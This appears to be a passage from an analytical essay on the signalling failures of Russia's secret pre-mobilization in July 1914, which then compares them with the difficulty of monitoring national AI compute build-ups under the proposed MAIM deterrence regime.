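Fearon shows how an advantage in moving first also narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Two states have to divide $100. War would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $40, so each side needs at least that much to stay at peace. At 70 per cent, attacking is worth $50, and only an even split can keep the peace.

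Fearon thinks that leaders in 1914 saw the advantages of striking first as so large that a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war. He does not think they saw attack as the best choice whatever happened. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years, and during the crisis the military case for striking first competed with political reasons for letting the other side strike first.

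### What the calculation leaves out

Germany had more choices than the two in the model. It could also send warnings, match the Russian measures with precautions of its own, or wait another day for news, and it did some of each.

The model also treats only a deliberate general war as dangerous, but an attempt to coerce Austria-Hungary could end in war too. If the chance of that were one in three, the probability of war after the preparatory measures would be about 0.35 instead of 0.24. German leaders also saw a loss in continued peace, because they expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917. If they put that loss at 40, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Both corrections make early action look more attractive.

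Germany received false reports about Russia along with true ones, and its officials did not all attend to the same things, so treating it as a single, accurate observer is also a simplification. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organizational interests affect which indicators people find credible, so political leaders and intelligence services may read the same rival differently. German behaviour in July fits this argument. Colonel von Griesheim's board followed troop trains and border guards, while Wilhelm was most enraged by a sentence in a telegram from his cousin.

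The calculation's most serious omission is the possibility that Russia had no settled intention on 26 July. It assumes that Russia had one and was hiding it. But Sazonov wanted mainly to coerce Austria-Hungary, the generals wanted to be ready for a war they expected, and Nicholas changed his mind about general mobilization twice in two days. Even a perfectly placed spy could have reported what each man hoped for, but not what the government would do four days later.

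### What secrecy did to the signal

Some Russian ministers wanted to send Germany a message. Konno quotes Krivoshein, the minister of agriculture, telling his colleagues on 24 July that Russia was not ready, but that a firm stand was the only way to influence Germany. Such a stand could influence Germany only if Germany saw it, but the government hoped Germany would not notice the measures it put into force two days later.

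When the Germans noticed the preparations, they also learned that Russia had tried to hide them. Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, takes the secrecy to show that Russian leaders knew the risks, but it is much weaker evidence of what they wanted. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a Russia set on general war would conceal its preparations nine times in ten, and any other Russia six times in ten. Discovering the concealment would then raise the probability of general war from about 0.24 to about 0.33.

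The greater damage was to the credibility of Russia's later statements. Sazonov's diplomacy depended on convincing Germany that Russia would mobilize only against Austria-Hungary. Nobody could verify that promise in advance, so its value depended on German trust, and the assurances of 26 to 29 July had already lost Russia most of that trust. By the time Sazonov announced a mobilization that really was geographically limited, the Germans had seen Russian infantry digging in outside the announced area.

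Secrecy also gave the Germans a reason to hurry. Van Evera (1984) writes in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that the temptation to move first grows with how secretly each side can mobilize, how far a secret mobilization would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory that shift would let a state take or hold. Germans who had found some hidden measures had to allow for others they had not found. This suspicion had some basis. According to Trachtenberg, the French urged Russia on 30 July to claim that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace while continuing them.

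A state can, however, keep something from the public and still tell a rival. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) discusses a case in which Germany privately conveyed its position to Russia. German leaders had not staked their reputation in public or made any obvious sacrifice, so most theories of signalling imply that Russia should have learned nothing, but it did learn something. Sazonov could likewise have told Pourtalès in confidence what the regulation did and did not allow. Pourtalès might not have believed him, but German officers could have checked some of what he said against their own reports. The drawback, which Fearon describes in general terms, is that a state that explains its preparations gives away part of the advantage it hoped to gain from them.

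### Credibility and danger

Trachtenberg's essay suggests that open measures would have been dangerous too, for the same reason that they would have been convincing. Credibility and risk, he writes, are "two sides to a coin". A step that could not lead to war is no evidence that a government is willing to fight one. Russia's preparations were evidence of resolve because they risked provoking Germany, but that risk existed whether or not Russia was resolved.

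Trachtenberg uses this to criticize the idea that military schedules cut short a promising negotiation. Until late in the crisis, German leaders hoped that Russia was bluffing. On 30 July a Bavarian diplomat reported that Bethmann was still unsure. Trachtenberg thinks that serious diplomacy began because military measures made the danger of war real, and that the news of partial mobilization made Bethmann turn on Vienna.

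The same news could also lead to the opposite conclusion, that if Russia was this hostile while Germany could still hold its own, Germany might do better to fight now than to face a stronger Russia later. Trachtenberg thinks one cannot know in advance which response will prevail, and that Bethmann was drawn to both.

His argument fits the partial mobilization better than the Period Preparatory to War. The partial mobilization, which Russia announced, helped to bring German pressure on Austria-Hungary, while the hidden measures of the Period Preparatory to War brought mainly threats. Two episodes a few days apart cannot prove a rule, and Grey's warning makes it hard to say how much the Russian announcement achieved alone. But the hidden measures carried much of the risk of an open challenge, and the way Russia had planned them gave up most of the benefit.

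The main objection to openness is that it might have provoked Germany sooner. On 26 July Bethmann threatened to mobilize over any preparations aimed at Germany. A public announcement that day, covering Warsaw and Vilna, would have forced him to carry out the threat or visibly abandon it, and it would have given Moltke his best argument several days early. But the Germans learned of the preparations almost at once and still did not mobilize, so secrecy seems to have gained Russia little time. It may have gained some, because a government can ignore a doubtful report more easily than a proclamation.

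Russia could also have prepared openly and only against Austria-Hungary, since the regulation let ministers limit the area. A Russia planning a general war would have been very reluctant to leave its German frontier unready, so this restraint would have been a costly signal in Fearon's sense, and far more informative than any word of honour. But it would also have left the Warsaw district, and the two corps guarding the Lublin–Kovel railway, unprepared if Germany attacked after all. Russian generals were less willing to run that risk than any other, although it was what would have made the signal believable.

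## Did the Russian measures cause Germany to go to war?

Germany mobilized after Russia did, but that sequence does not show that the Russian measures caused Germany to go to war. If German leaders had settled on war early in July, the measures only gave them a date and an excuse. If they were gambling that Russia would stay out, the measures may have led to war. The evidence favours the second explanation, and it also suggests that Russia's general mobilization mattered far more than the secret preparations, which mainly made generals on both sides hurry.

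### Pretext, reaction or preference

Fritz Fischer made the best-known case that Germany used the Russian measures as an excuse for war, in books published in 1961 and 1969. He argued that by early July the German government had decided to use the murders in Sarajevo to bring about a war against France and Russia. In his account, it knew that Russia would not let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, and it wanted Russia to mobilize first so that the German public would support the war and Britain might stay out. He believed Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not ordered general mobilization.

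In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg accepts that German leaders thought war in 1914 would be better than war in 1917. But he thinks the pressure on Bethmann in the last days of July came largely from what the army was learning about Russia, which Fischer mostly leaves out.

The political scientist Dale Copeland replies in the same debate that we first have to know how each government ranked the possible outcomes. The table shows two rankings for Germany. Copeland defends the one on the left and attributes the one on the right to Trachtenberg.

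| Rank | If Germany wanted war | If Germany was taking a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with allied support | War confined to the Balkans |
| 2 | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | Peace as it stood before the crisis |
| 4 | Peace as it stood before the crisis | Continental war with allied support |
| 5 | Continental war without allied support | Continental war without allied support |

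Game theorists call the left-hand ranking "deadlock", in which a government prefers war to any settlement on offer. If Germany held this ranking, Russian restraint could have delayed the war or removed the pretext for it, but Germany would still have wanted war. The right-hand ranking belongs to a game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. If Germany held that ranking, Russia's actions could have changed what Germany did.

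The historian Stephen Schuker agrees with Copeland. In Jervis's summary, Schuker holds that Germany was set on going ahead and delayed mostly to put the blame on others. He adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile.

### German policy before 26 July

German leaders' statements from before 26 July are especially useful evidence because Russia had not yet begun its measures. Moltke's are the most incriminating. At a meeting with Wilhelm on 8 December 1912, often called the "War Council", he said that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Jagow recalled after the war that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to pursue a policy aimed at provoking a war soon, while Germany could still win. Van Evera quotes both remarks. Jagow had reasons to shift blame to the army, but his account is consistent with what Moltke said in 1912.

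Fischer went further and argued that those at the 1912 meeting had decided on war and merely postponed it. Almost all historians have since dropped that claim, and in 1988 Fischer denied having made it.

It is less clear what the civilian leaders expected. In February 1913 Bethmann warned Vienna that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia without an immense loss of prestige. If he still believed this in July 1914, he expected such an attack to bring Russia in. But Trachtenberg points out that in 1913 Bethmann was trying to hold Austria-Hungary back, so he had a reason to stress the danger. A diary entry on the German leaders' discussion of 5 July 1914 says they expected the Russians not to join in if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. The historian John Röhl, who shares Fischer's general view, calls this the unanimous opinion of the emperor, the chancellor and the army leadership.

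Jagow's letter of 18 July supports the same conclusion. According to Trachtenberg, Jagow wrote that Russia was not yet ready to fight, and concluded that it would want to avoid war and that the conflict could stay local. Fischer, by contrast, presented the letter as an argument for fighting Russia at once.

Copeland relies on a conversation of 8 July recorded in Riezler's diary. Bethmann said that if war came "from the East", so that Germany fought for Austria-Hungary and not the other way round, Germany had a prospect of winning. If war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente of France, Russia and Britain. Copeland takes "still" to show that war was the first choice and a diplomatic victory the second. The word is weak evidence for that ranking, because Bethmann could equally have been reassuring himself before taking a risk that both outcomes were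 bearable.

Copeland's better argument rests on a comparison with the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia kept strengthened forces on their common border for months and Germany restrained Vienna instead of mobilizing. Russian preparations were therefore not enough by themselves to make Germany fight. Copeland argues that Berlin preferred to wait for a better moment because the German army was still expanding and the Kiel Canal was unfinished.

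The comparison is imperfect because Russia had done much less in 1912 than it did in July 1914, and Austria-Hungary had not declared war on Serbia. But Germany's policy changed before Russia did anything. Germany encouraged Vienna on 5 July, having earlier held it back, so the Russian measures cannot explain that change.

### Bethmann's pressure on Vienna

Bethmann's telegrams to Vienna during the night of 29–30 July are the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that Germany wanted war throughout. A government with the left-hand preferences had no reason to demand a settlement that Austria-Hungary might accept. Copeland's essay does not discuss these telegrams, though it says generally that the Germans managed the diplomacy to make a negotiated peace unfeasible. Bethmann may have wanted a record of having tried for a settlement, but that hardly required telling an ally at three in the morning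 that Germany refused to be dragged into a world war.

Van Evera suggests a ranking between the two in the table. Germany probably preferred a continental war against France and Russia to the existing peace, provided that Austria-Hungary fought too and the German public thought the cause was just. It preferred the existing peace to a war that also included Britain. On this view, the telegrams were a belated attempt to turn back once Britain seemed likely to fight, which fits their timing after Grey's warning. Copeland leaves Britain out of his rankings for simplicity, but Britain seems to have been the deciding factor that night.

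If Van Evera's ranking is right, Russia's general mobilization becomes more important, because by 30 July Germany faced a war that it liked less than peace. Its chancellor had also begun to retreat. The obvious candidate for explaining why Germany still went to war two days later is the news of the mobilization, which arrived from St Petersburg on 31 July.

Van Evera writes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, which would make the general mobilization "sufficient but not necessary to cause the war". Moltke's conduct on 30 July gives this claim some support, but Bethmann's does not, because he answered the partial mobilization with an appeal to Russia and held the generals off until noon on 31 July.

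### Moltke and the lost days

Moltke had wanted a war before the crisis, but he began pressing hard for mobilization only on 30 July, as reports of Russian troop movements came in. He may have been looking for an excuse, or he may have been afraid of losing Germany's head start. The reports explain the timing of his demands much better than his readiness to fight.

German officers also disagreed about how much the lost days mattered. Moltke told Austria-Hungary on 30 July that every hour of delay made things worse. Falkenhayn, the war minister, seems to have thought that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first, although at other moments he too wanted to move early. Van Evera estimates that governments in July 1914 detected most secret mobilization measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. A state that mobilized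 first could therefore gain at most two to four days on a rival that responded promptly. Germany did not respond promptly to the Period Preparatory to War, so Russia's lead lasted longer, but it consisted of preparations, not a mobilized army.

Such a small lead could seem fatal only if people believed that an attacker could exploit it. Van Evera calls this belief the "cult of the offensive". Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, yet soldiers across Europe taught that attack would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if each man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for defenders lying in trenches being harder to hit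 than attackers walking towards them.

German leaders also feared that delay would lose them territory. Bethmann said on 1 August that if Germany fell behind Russia in mobilizing, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at the Russians' mercy. Four weeks later the Germans destroyed an invading Russian army in East Prussia, despite Russia's early start. Nobody in Berlin could have counted on that victory in July, but it suggests that Moltke overestimated the harm a few days' delay would do.

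Germany was in a hurry partly for reasons unrelated to Russia. Its advance through Belgium depended on the railway junction at Liège, a fortified city that the army had to take by surprise, before the Belgians could strengthen its defences or blow up the bridges and tunnels. German mobilization would prompt the Belgians to act, so the attack had to follow almost at once. The army kept the planned attack so secret that Bethmann probably did not know of it. Even if Russia had been slower, Germany could not have mobilized and waited without changing its plan.

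Van Evera thinks Germany would have done better to keep the older plan of Moltke's uncle, which was to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Under that plan, a few days of Russian preparation would have been a minor problem. The Russian measures were dangerous to Germany largely because Germany planned to invade Belgium and France.

### The wait for Russia to move first

Any government that thinks war likely wants to look like the victim, whether or not it wants the war. Bethmann's wish that Russia should mobilize first, which is central to Fischer's case, therefore proves less than Fischer thought. France also wanted to look like the victim. According to notes of a French cabinet meeting on 30 July, the Germans should put themselves in the wrong for the sake of public opinion. When Germany declared war on France on 3 August, President Raymond Poincaré wrote that no declaration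 of war had ever been received with such satisfaction.

The wait also counts against a strong version of Trachtenberg's argument. If the Russian preparations had left Germany no choice, Bethmann could not have let them continue. He let them continue until 31 July because securing British neutrality and support at home mattered more to him than the army's alarm.

Fischer also argued that Bethmann did not regard Russia's general mobilization as decisive, but Trachtenberg checked the minutes and found two mistakes in this argument. Fischer quoted Bethmann telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russian mobilization was not comparable to that of western European states and that Russia did not want war. If Bethmann believed this, he chose war freely when he could have kept negotiating. According to Trachtenberg, however, Bethmann was speaking of the partial mobilization, because Berlin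 did not yet know of the general one, and he was summarizing Sazonov's explanation before giving objections to it.

Schuker defends Fischer by pointing to the hard conditions he worked under in East German archives, and suggests that some of the faults come from cuts and debatable translations in the English editions. Blaming the English editions does not work well here, because the historian Volker Berghahn drew the same wrong conclusion from the German edition, and Niall Ferguson then took it from Berghahn.

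On 31 July a Bavarian general saw "beaming faces everywhere" and people shaking hands in the corridors of the War Ministry in Berlin. Yet a day earlier the Russian attaché in Paris had noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French General Staff. The men who had to decide for Germany were also less cheerful than the officers in the corridors. Wilhelm wrote on 30 July that a net had been thrown over Germany's head. That night Moltke, who was in tears according to his adjutant's papers, told the adjutant that Britain would join the war and that nobody knew how it would end.

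Copeland has stronger evidence from the last two days. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August even though it did not expect to fight the Russian army for weeks and its ultimatum had threatened only mobilization. Copeland thinks Germany did this to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching an agreement. On 31 July a senior Foreign Office official reportedly said that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down at the last moment. On 1 August, when Wilhelm briefly believed that France would stay neutral and wanted to halt the advance in the west, Moltke remarked that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

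The official's remark comes third-hand, through the memoirs of the British ambassador Buchanan. Moltke may have been thinking of his timetable, since he had just protested that stopping would throw the whole army into disorder. Even so, some German leaders clearly no longer wanted a way out. But both remarks date from after the news of Russia's general mobilization, so they are poor evidence of what Bethmann wanted on 5 July, or on the night he was pressing Vienna to settle.

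### Why Russia did not play for time

Russia had good reason to avoid a war until it finished its new railways and its army programme, which would increase the peacetime army by about 40 per cent. Copeland argues that a rising power wants delay, so Russia and France must have acted as they did because they thought Germany had already made war inevitable. On this view, their only remaining choice was whether to fight together or separately. If so, the Russian measures resulted from German policy and were not an independent cause of the war.

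This explains the general mobilization of 30 July better than the preparations of 26 July. Sazonov still hoped on 26 July that a partial mobilization would restrain Vienna, and Germany had not yet threatened Russia when Nicholas approved the first measures. Yanushkevich later said that the Russians had known Germany was longing for war before Russia's armaments were complete, but by then he had a strong motive to say so.

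Waiting was also risky for Russia. Sazonov valued the Serbian and Bulgarian armies as "five hundred thousand bayonets to guard the Balkans" (quoted in Van Evera). If Austria-Hungary destroyed the Serbian part of that force, Russia might be in a weaker position by 1917 even with a larger army. Sazonov feared that Bulgaria would follow Serbia and that Germany would end up on the Black Sea.

Trachtenberg puts more weight on politics in St Petersburg. Pyotr Stolypin, prime minister until 1911, had insisted that Russia avoid war in almost any circumstances. By 1914 the press and much of the educated public expected the government to support the Slavs, and Sazonov largely agreed. Few ministers wanted war, but most would accept one over Serbia without examining the state of the army very closely.

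These explanations are compatible, but the Russian measures play a different role in each. If Germany had decided on war, Russian leaders judged its intentions correctly and lost little by preparing. If Germany was still gambling, their preparations made the attack they were guarding against more likely.

### Three other courses Russia could have taken

If Russia had left its troops in their summer camps on 26 July, Austria-Hungary would still have declared war on Serbia two days later. Sazonov would still have wanted a partial mobilization. But Bethmann would have had little reason to send the warning of 29 July that so alarmed Sazonov, Moltke would have lost his best argument, and Nicholas could not have told Wilhelm about measures decided "five days ago".

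These gains would have kept the peace only if they outweighed an obvious drawback. Without the secret measures, Russian generals would have been less ready and more afraid of a German attack, so they might have demanded general mobilization sooner. Nicholas would have had to refuse them for several days while Vienna considered its answer, but in reality he held out for less than a day. Forgoing the secret measures would probably not have been enough on its own to keep the peace.

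A partial mobilization without a general one had better prospects, because Nicholas only had to keep to a decision he had already made. Bethmann's deadline for deciding on German mobilization was noon on 31 July. News of Russia's order for general mobilization arrived shortly before then, so we don't know what he would have decided without it, but his reasons for waiting would still have applied. Grey had also told Lichnowsky on 29 July that, if Germany accepted mediation, he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary, with Serbia punished and Russia consenting.

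Avoiding war would still have required several people to act differently. Vienna would have had to stop at Belgrade, although Moltke was urging it to mobilize against Russia. Bethmann would have had to overrule Moltke again, and the Russian generals would have had to accept the disorder they feared. Albertini, whose history of the crisis Trachtenberg follows closely, thought Grey's diplomacy was sound but six or seven days late. Trachtenberg largely agrees that the general mobilization cut short a process that might have led to a settlement. If Copeland is right, Germany would have used any extra days to provoke Russia again.

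Open measures with stated limits would have needed the most preparation. Van Evera points out that Russia's war plans were offensive, so all its preparations were in effect preparations to attack, and Britain had no purely defensive steps to which it could ask Russia to limit itself. Grey later wrote that if he had asked Russia not to mobilize, Sazonov would have replied that Germany was much readier and that delay was a tremendous risk. Russia would also have needed a plan for mobilizing only the four districts, which it did not have, and a way to protect the Lublin–Kovel railway.

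Sazonov would also have had to give up secrecy, which he seems to have overrated. Albertini believed Sazonov thought even a general mobilization could stay hidden for a while, and repeated a second-hand story that the Foreign Ministry was stunned when the German ambassador walked in with a red mobilization poster.

Observers at Wirballen and Mława could have confirmed that the northern frontier was quiet, which would have met the condition Jagow gave on 27 July. It would not have addressed Moltke's concern about how Austria-Hungary would respond to a mobilization in the south. Limits on the Russian army could have kept the peace only if the Austro-Hungarian army had also been limited, for example by the halt in Belgrade that Bethmann was asking for.

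## How a build-up of AI computing power could be misread

Limits on an army reassure a rival only if the rival can check them, and in 1914 observers on the frontier could at least see whether regiments were gathering. Some strategists expect this problem to be harder for governments with compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of the build-up is happening in the open. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) counts it among the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on it this year, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP, and the world total will be almost $1 trillion.

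Strategists worry that these chips might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. If AI systems could do AI research without human help, each generation could design a better one, and the first country to reach that point might pull far ahead of its rivals. A government that feared this would look for early signs of it in a rival's projects, and might be tempted to attack before the rival pulled ahead.

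### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to feel that temptation. They propose turning it into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. The rivals might begin by secretly degrading a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

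The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, so MAIM depends much more on good intelligence.

The state would have to find its rival's main AI projects, work out which were dangerous, and judge how close they were to success while there was still time to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer service. They propose inspections and compare this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory.

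*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, estimates how likely such a system is to slow AI down. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by six months or more, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The inputs are one person's judgement, but they show that the prediction can fail at several points.

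RAND, an American research organization, has published several more sceptical assessments. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a state highly confident that it could destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, falling behind would be less dangerous than many people assume. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts. Likewise, the German generals' fear of delay mattered in 1914 whether or not it was justified.

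### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold sets out the main practical objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American officials wrongly concluding that China is surging ahead and activating their plans for sabotage. The opposite mistake would be to miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, because algorithms are harder to watch than chips and buildings and may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.

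Arnold also doubts that intelligence services could keep up with sudden advances in many laboratories at once. The spying itself could raise tensions, because an agent who can follow a rival's progress is also well placed to steal its methods.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence by threat of attack needs a red line that a state must cross to get what it wants and that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested one, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think we are arguably already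 seeing the early stages, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

Even AI companies cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can gain abilities through further training or better tools. MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

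In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts there will be one decisive moment to watch for. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others. He and two RAND colleagues had already warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's work with almost paranoid attention.

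Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Without MAIM, states would still be poorly informed and afraid, but they would have no agreed ladder of responses. Hendrycks and Khoja defend automated AI research as a red line because in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a red line can deter without being precise. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

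The point about the race is fair, since abandoning MAIM would not give anyone better intelligence. The defence of ambiguity is weaker. A vague threat may discourage a deliberate grab for power, but it leaves a cautious government guessing which ordinary step will bring an attack. Germany's inconsistent warnings had that effect on Russia in July 1914. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can work without attribution. An anonymous attack may slow a project down, but it is hard to see how the victim could learn where the red line is without knowing who attacked or why.

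Researchers also disagree about protecting data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. An American government that followed RAND's advice only as a precaution could therefore alarm a Chinese government that reasoned like Hendrycks and Khoja.

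### What outsiders can measure

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. This is truer of AI's capabilities than of the hardware it runs on. The table lists what can be learned from the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Where large data centres are and how fast they are growing | Who uses them, and for what |
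| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips a site could be running | Whether the work is civilian or military |
| Suppliers' records | How much specialized equipment a buyer has received | Where the equipment went afterwards |
| Published models and tests | What released models can do | What unreleased models can do |

Electricity use is the easiest sign of a build-up to quantify. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)* estimates that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded that level, probably an undercount because the data omitted Chinese and corporate sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A cluster of that size is hard to run unnoticed on a public grid, although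 a state could perhaps generate the power secretly, for example with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

Small sites are much harder to pick out. The same 2023 estimate was that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts. At the lower end, electricity use does not distinguish a small AI cluster from hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, which also draw power around the clock. A developer could split 100,000 H100s among thirteen sites of about 10 megawatts each. Training across many sites is difficult, but developers are getting better at it.

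Any limit set in megawatts also loosens over time, because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, work that needs 130 megawatts today would need only about 32 megawatts in three years.

Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that one of 800 large data centres hides a dangerous project, and that a test detects that site nine times in ten but wrongly flags one harmless site in twenty. It would flag about 40 harmless sites, so any flagged site would have about a 2 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. An analyst would need other evidence before recommending an attack. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff could provide some of it. Germany had no such source close to the Russian leaders in 1914.

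It is even harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* suggests that patterns in power use may show whether a data centre is training a model or running a finished one. That would help enforce a limit on training, but it would be less useful for detecting automated AI research, which consists largely of running finished models. From outside, this might look much like a service answering customers' questions.

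Renting data centres abroad also makes a build-up harder to interpret. Suppose a company leases chips in a second country from an owner based in a third. A satellite can find the building, and the electricity supply gives a rough idea of its capacity, but neither identifies the tenant. An analyst who attributes all this computing power to the host country will overestimate that country's capacity and underestimate that of the tenant's country. The owner knows who pays the bill, though the payer may be a subsidiary or a reseller, and perhaps only the tenant knows what the chips are computing. Checking the chips' location would reveal nothing wrong, so an inspector would need rental records and some evidence about the work.

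### Preparation below the threshold

Most strategists compare the AI race with the Cold War. Roberts discusses 1914 in a blog post about AI as a threat to humanity, but focuses mainly on the railway timetables that governments could not easily stop once set in motion. The comparison with Russia's hidden preparations does not come from these writers, so it has had none of the criticism that MAIM has received.

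The closest similarity is that both kinds of preparation can proceed in stages without crossing a formal line. Russia recalled officers and guarded railways before it called up its reservists. A country racing towards superintelligence could secure electricity, install chips and train larger models, then gradually hand more of its research to AI. A country that only wanted better commercial services would do much the same until quite late.

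If a government published its planned data centres and their capacity, rivals could compare new construction with the plan. German officers had no such list of Russian measures in July 1914, and they mistook routine ones for parts of a secret mobilization. Inspectors could also compare the data centres with their designs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and look for undeclared chips in hidden rooms.

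The chips could also confirm their location, for example by replying to a trusted server that times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than about 150 kilometres from the server. Checks like this would make a secret stockpile harder to build, but they would not reveal how much research AI was doing at a declared site.

MIRI would therefore draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Factories and large buildings are easier to monitor than research, but the earlier line would also cover much harmless activity and delay some of AI's benefits. States would have to accept these drawbacks before anyone had shown that a particular project was dangerous.

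The main difference from 1914 is that AI research has no recognizable last stage equivalent to Russia's public call-up of reservists. A company could go from using AI assistants to relying on AI researchers without any change an outsider would notice.

### A build-up said to be aimed elsewhere

Russia told Germany that its mobilization was directed only at Austria-Hungary. A government might similarly say that its data centres serve hospitals and businesses, or that its military AI is meant for a different opponent. Either statement could be true when it is made but might not stay true.

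Redirecting an army took days, and the trains were visible. A data centre can switch from serving customers to military research by loading different software, without changing its location and perhaps with little change in its electricity use. This is the most important difference from the Russian case, and it means that an inspector who finds only civilian work one day learns little about what the data centre will be doing the next.

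Declarations of purpose would therefore do little by themselves, and occasional visits would do only slightly more. Chips that kept a continuous, tamper-resistant record of their work would help more, provided the record could distinguish one use from another. The record might show that a very large training run had taken place, but probably not whether the resulting model would be used to design medicines or weapons.

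Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so alike, and so widely used, that an inspector would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for their use to tell them apart. Such inspections could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and give military AI distinct hardware or safety procedures, so that outsiders can recognize it. This seems workable for drones and other weapons, but a general-purpose model doing AI research would be much harder to mark, because its builders could truthfully call it civilian until the government found a military use for it.

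### Assurances that nobody can check

Sukhomlinov truthfully gave his word of honour that there was no mobilization order, but this did not tell Germany what Russia would do next. Promises about AI have the same weakness. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Delaney argues that a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful could break a promise not to abuse superintelligence without much fear of punishment. One suggestion in Delaney's review is to build the restriction into the AI itself, so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks the creation of a successor without the same rule.

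Verification could still support narrower promises. Inspectors could check a pledge not to build above a certain size, and chip records might one day confirm that a state had kept to a limit on training. Sarah Kreps argues that rivals could learn much from published test results and the scale of each other's computing without seeing the models themselves. If a state repeatedly made checkable statements that proved correct, its rivals would have some reason to believe its other statements, a kind of trust that Russia lost in the last days of July.

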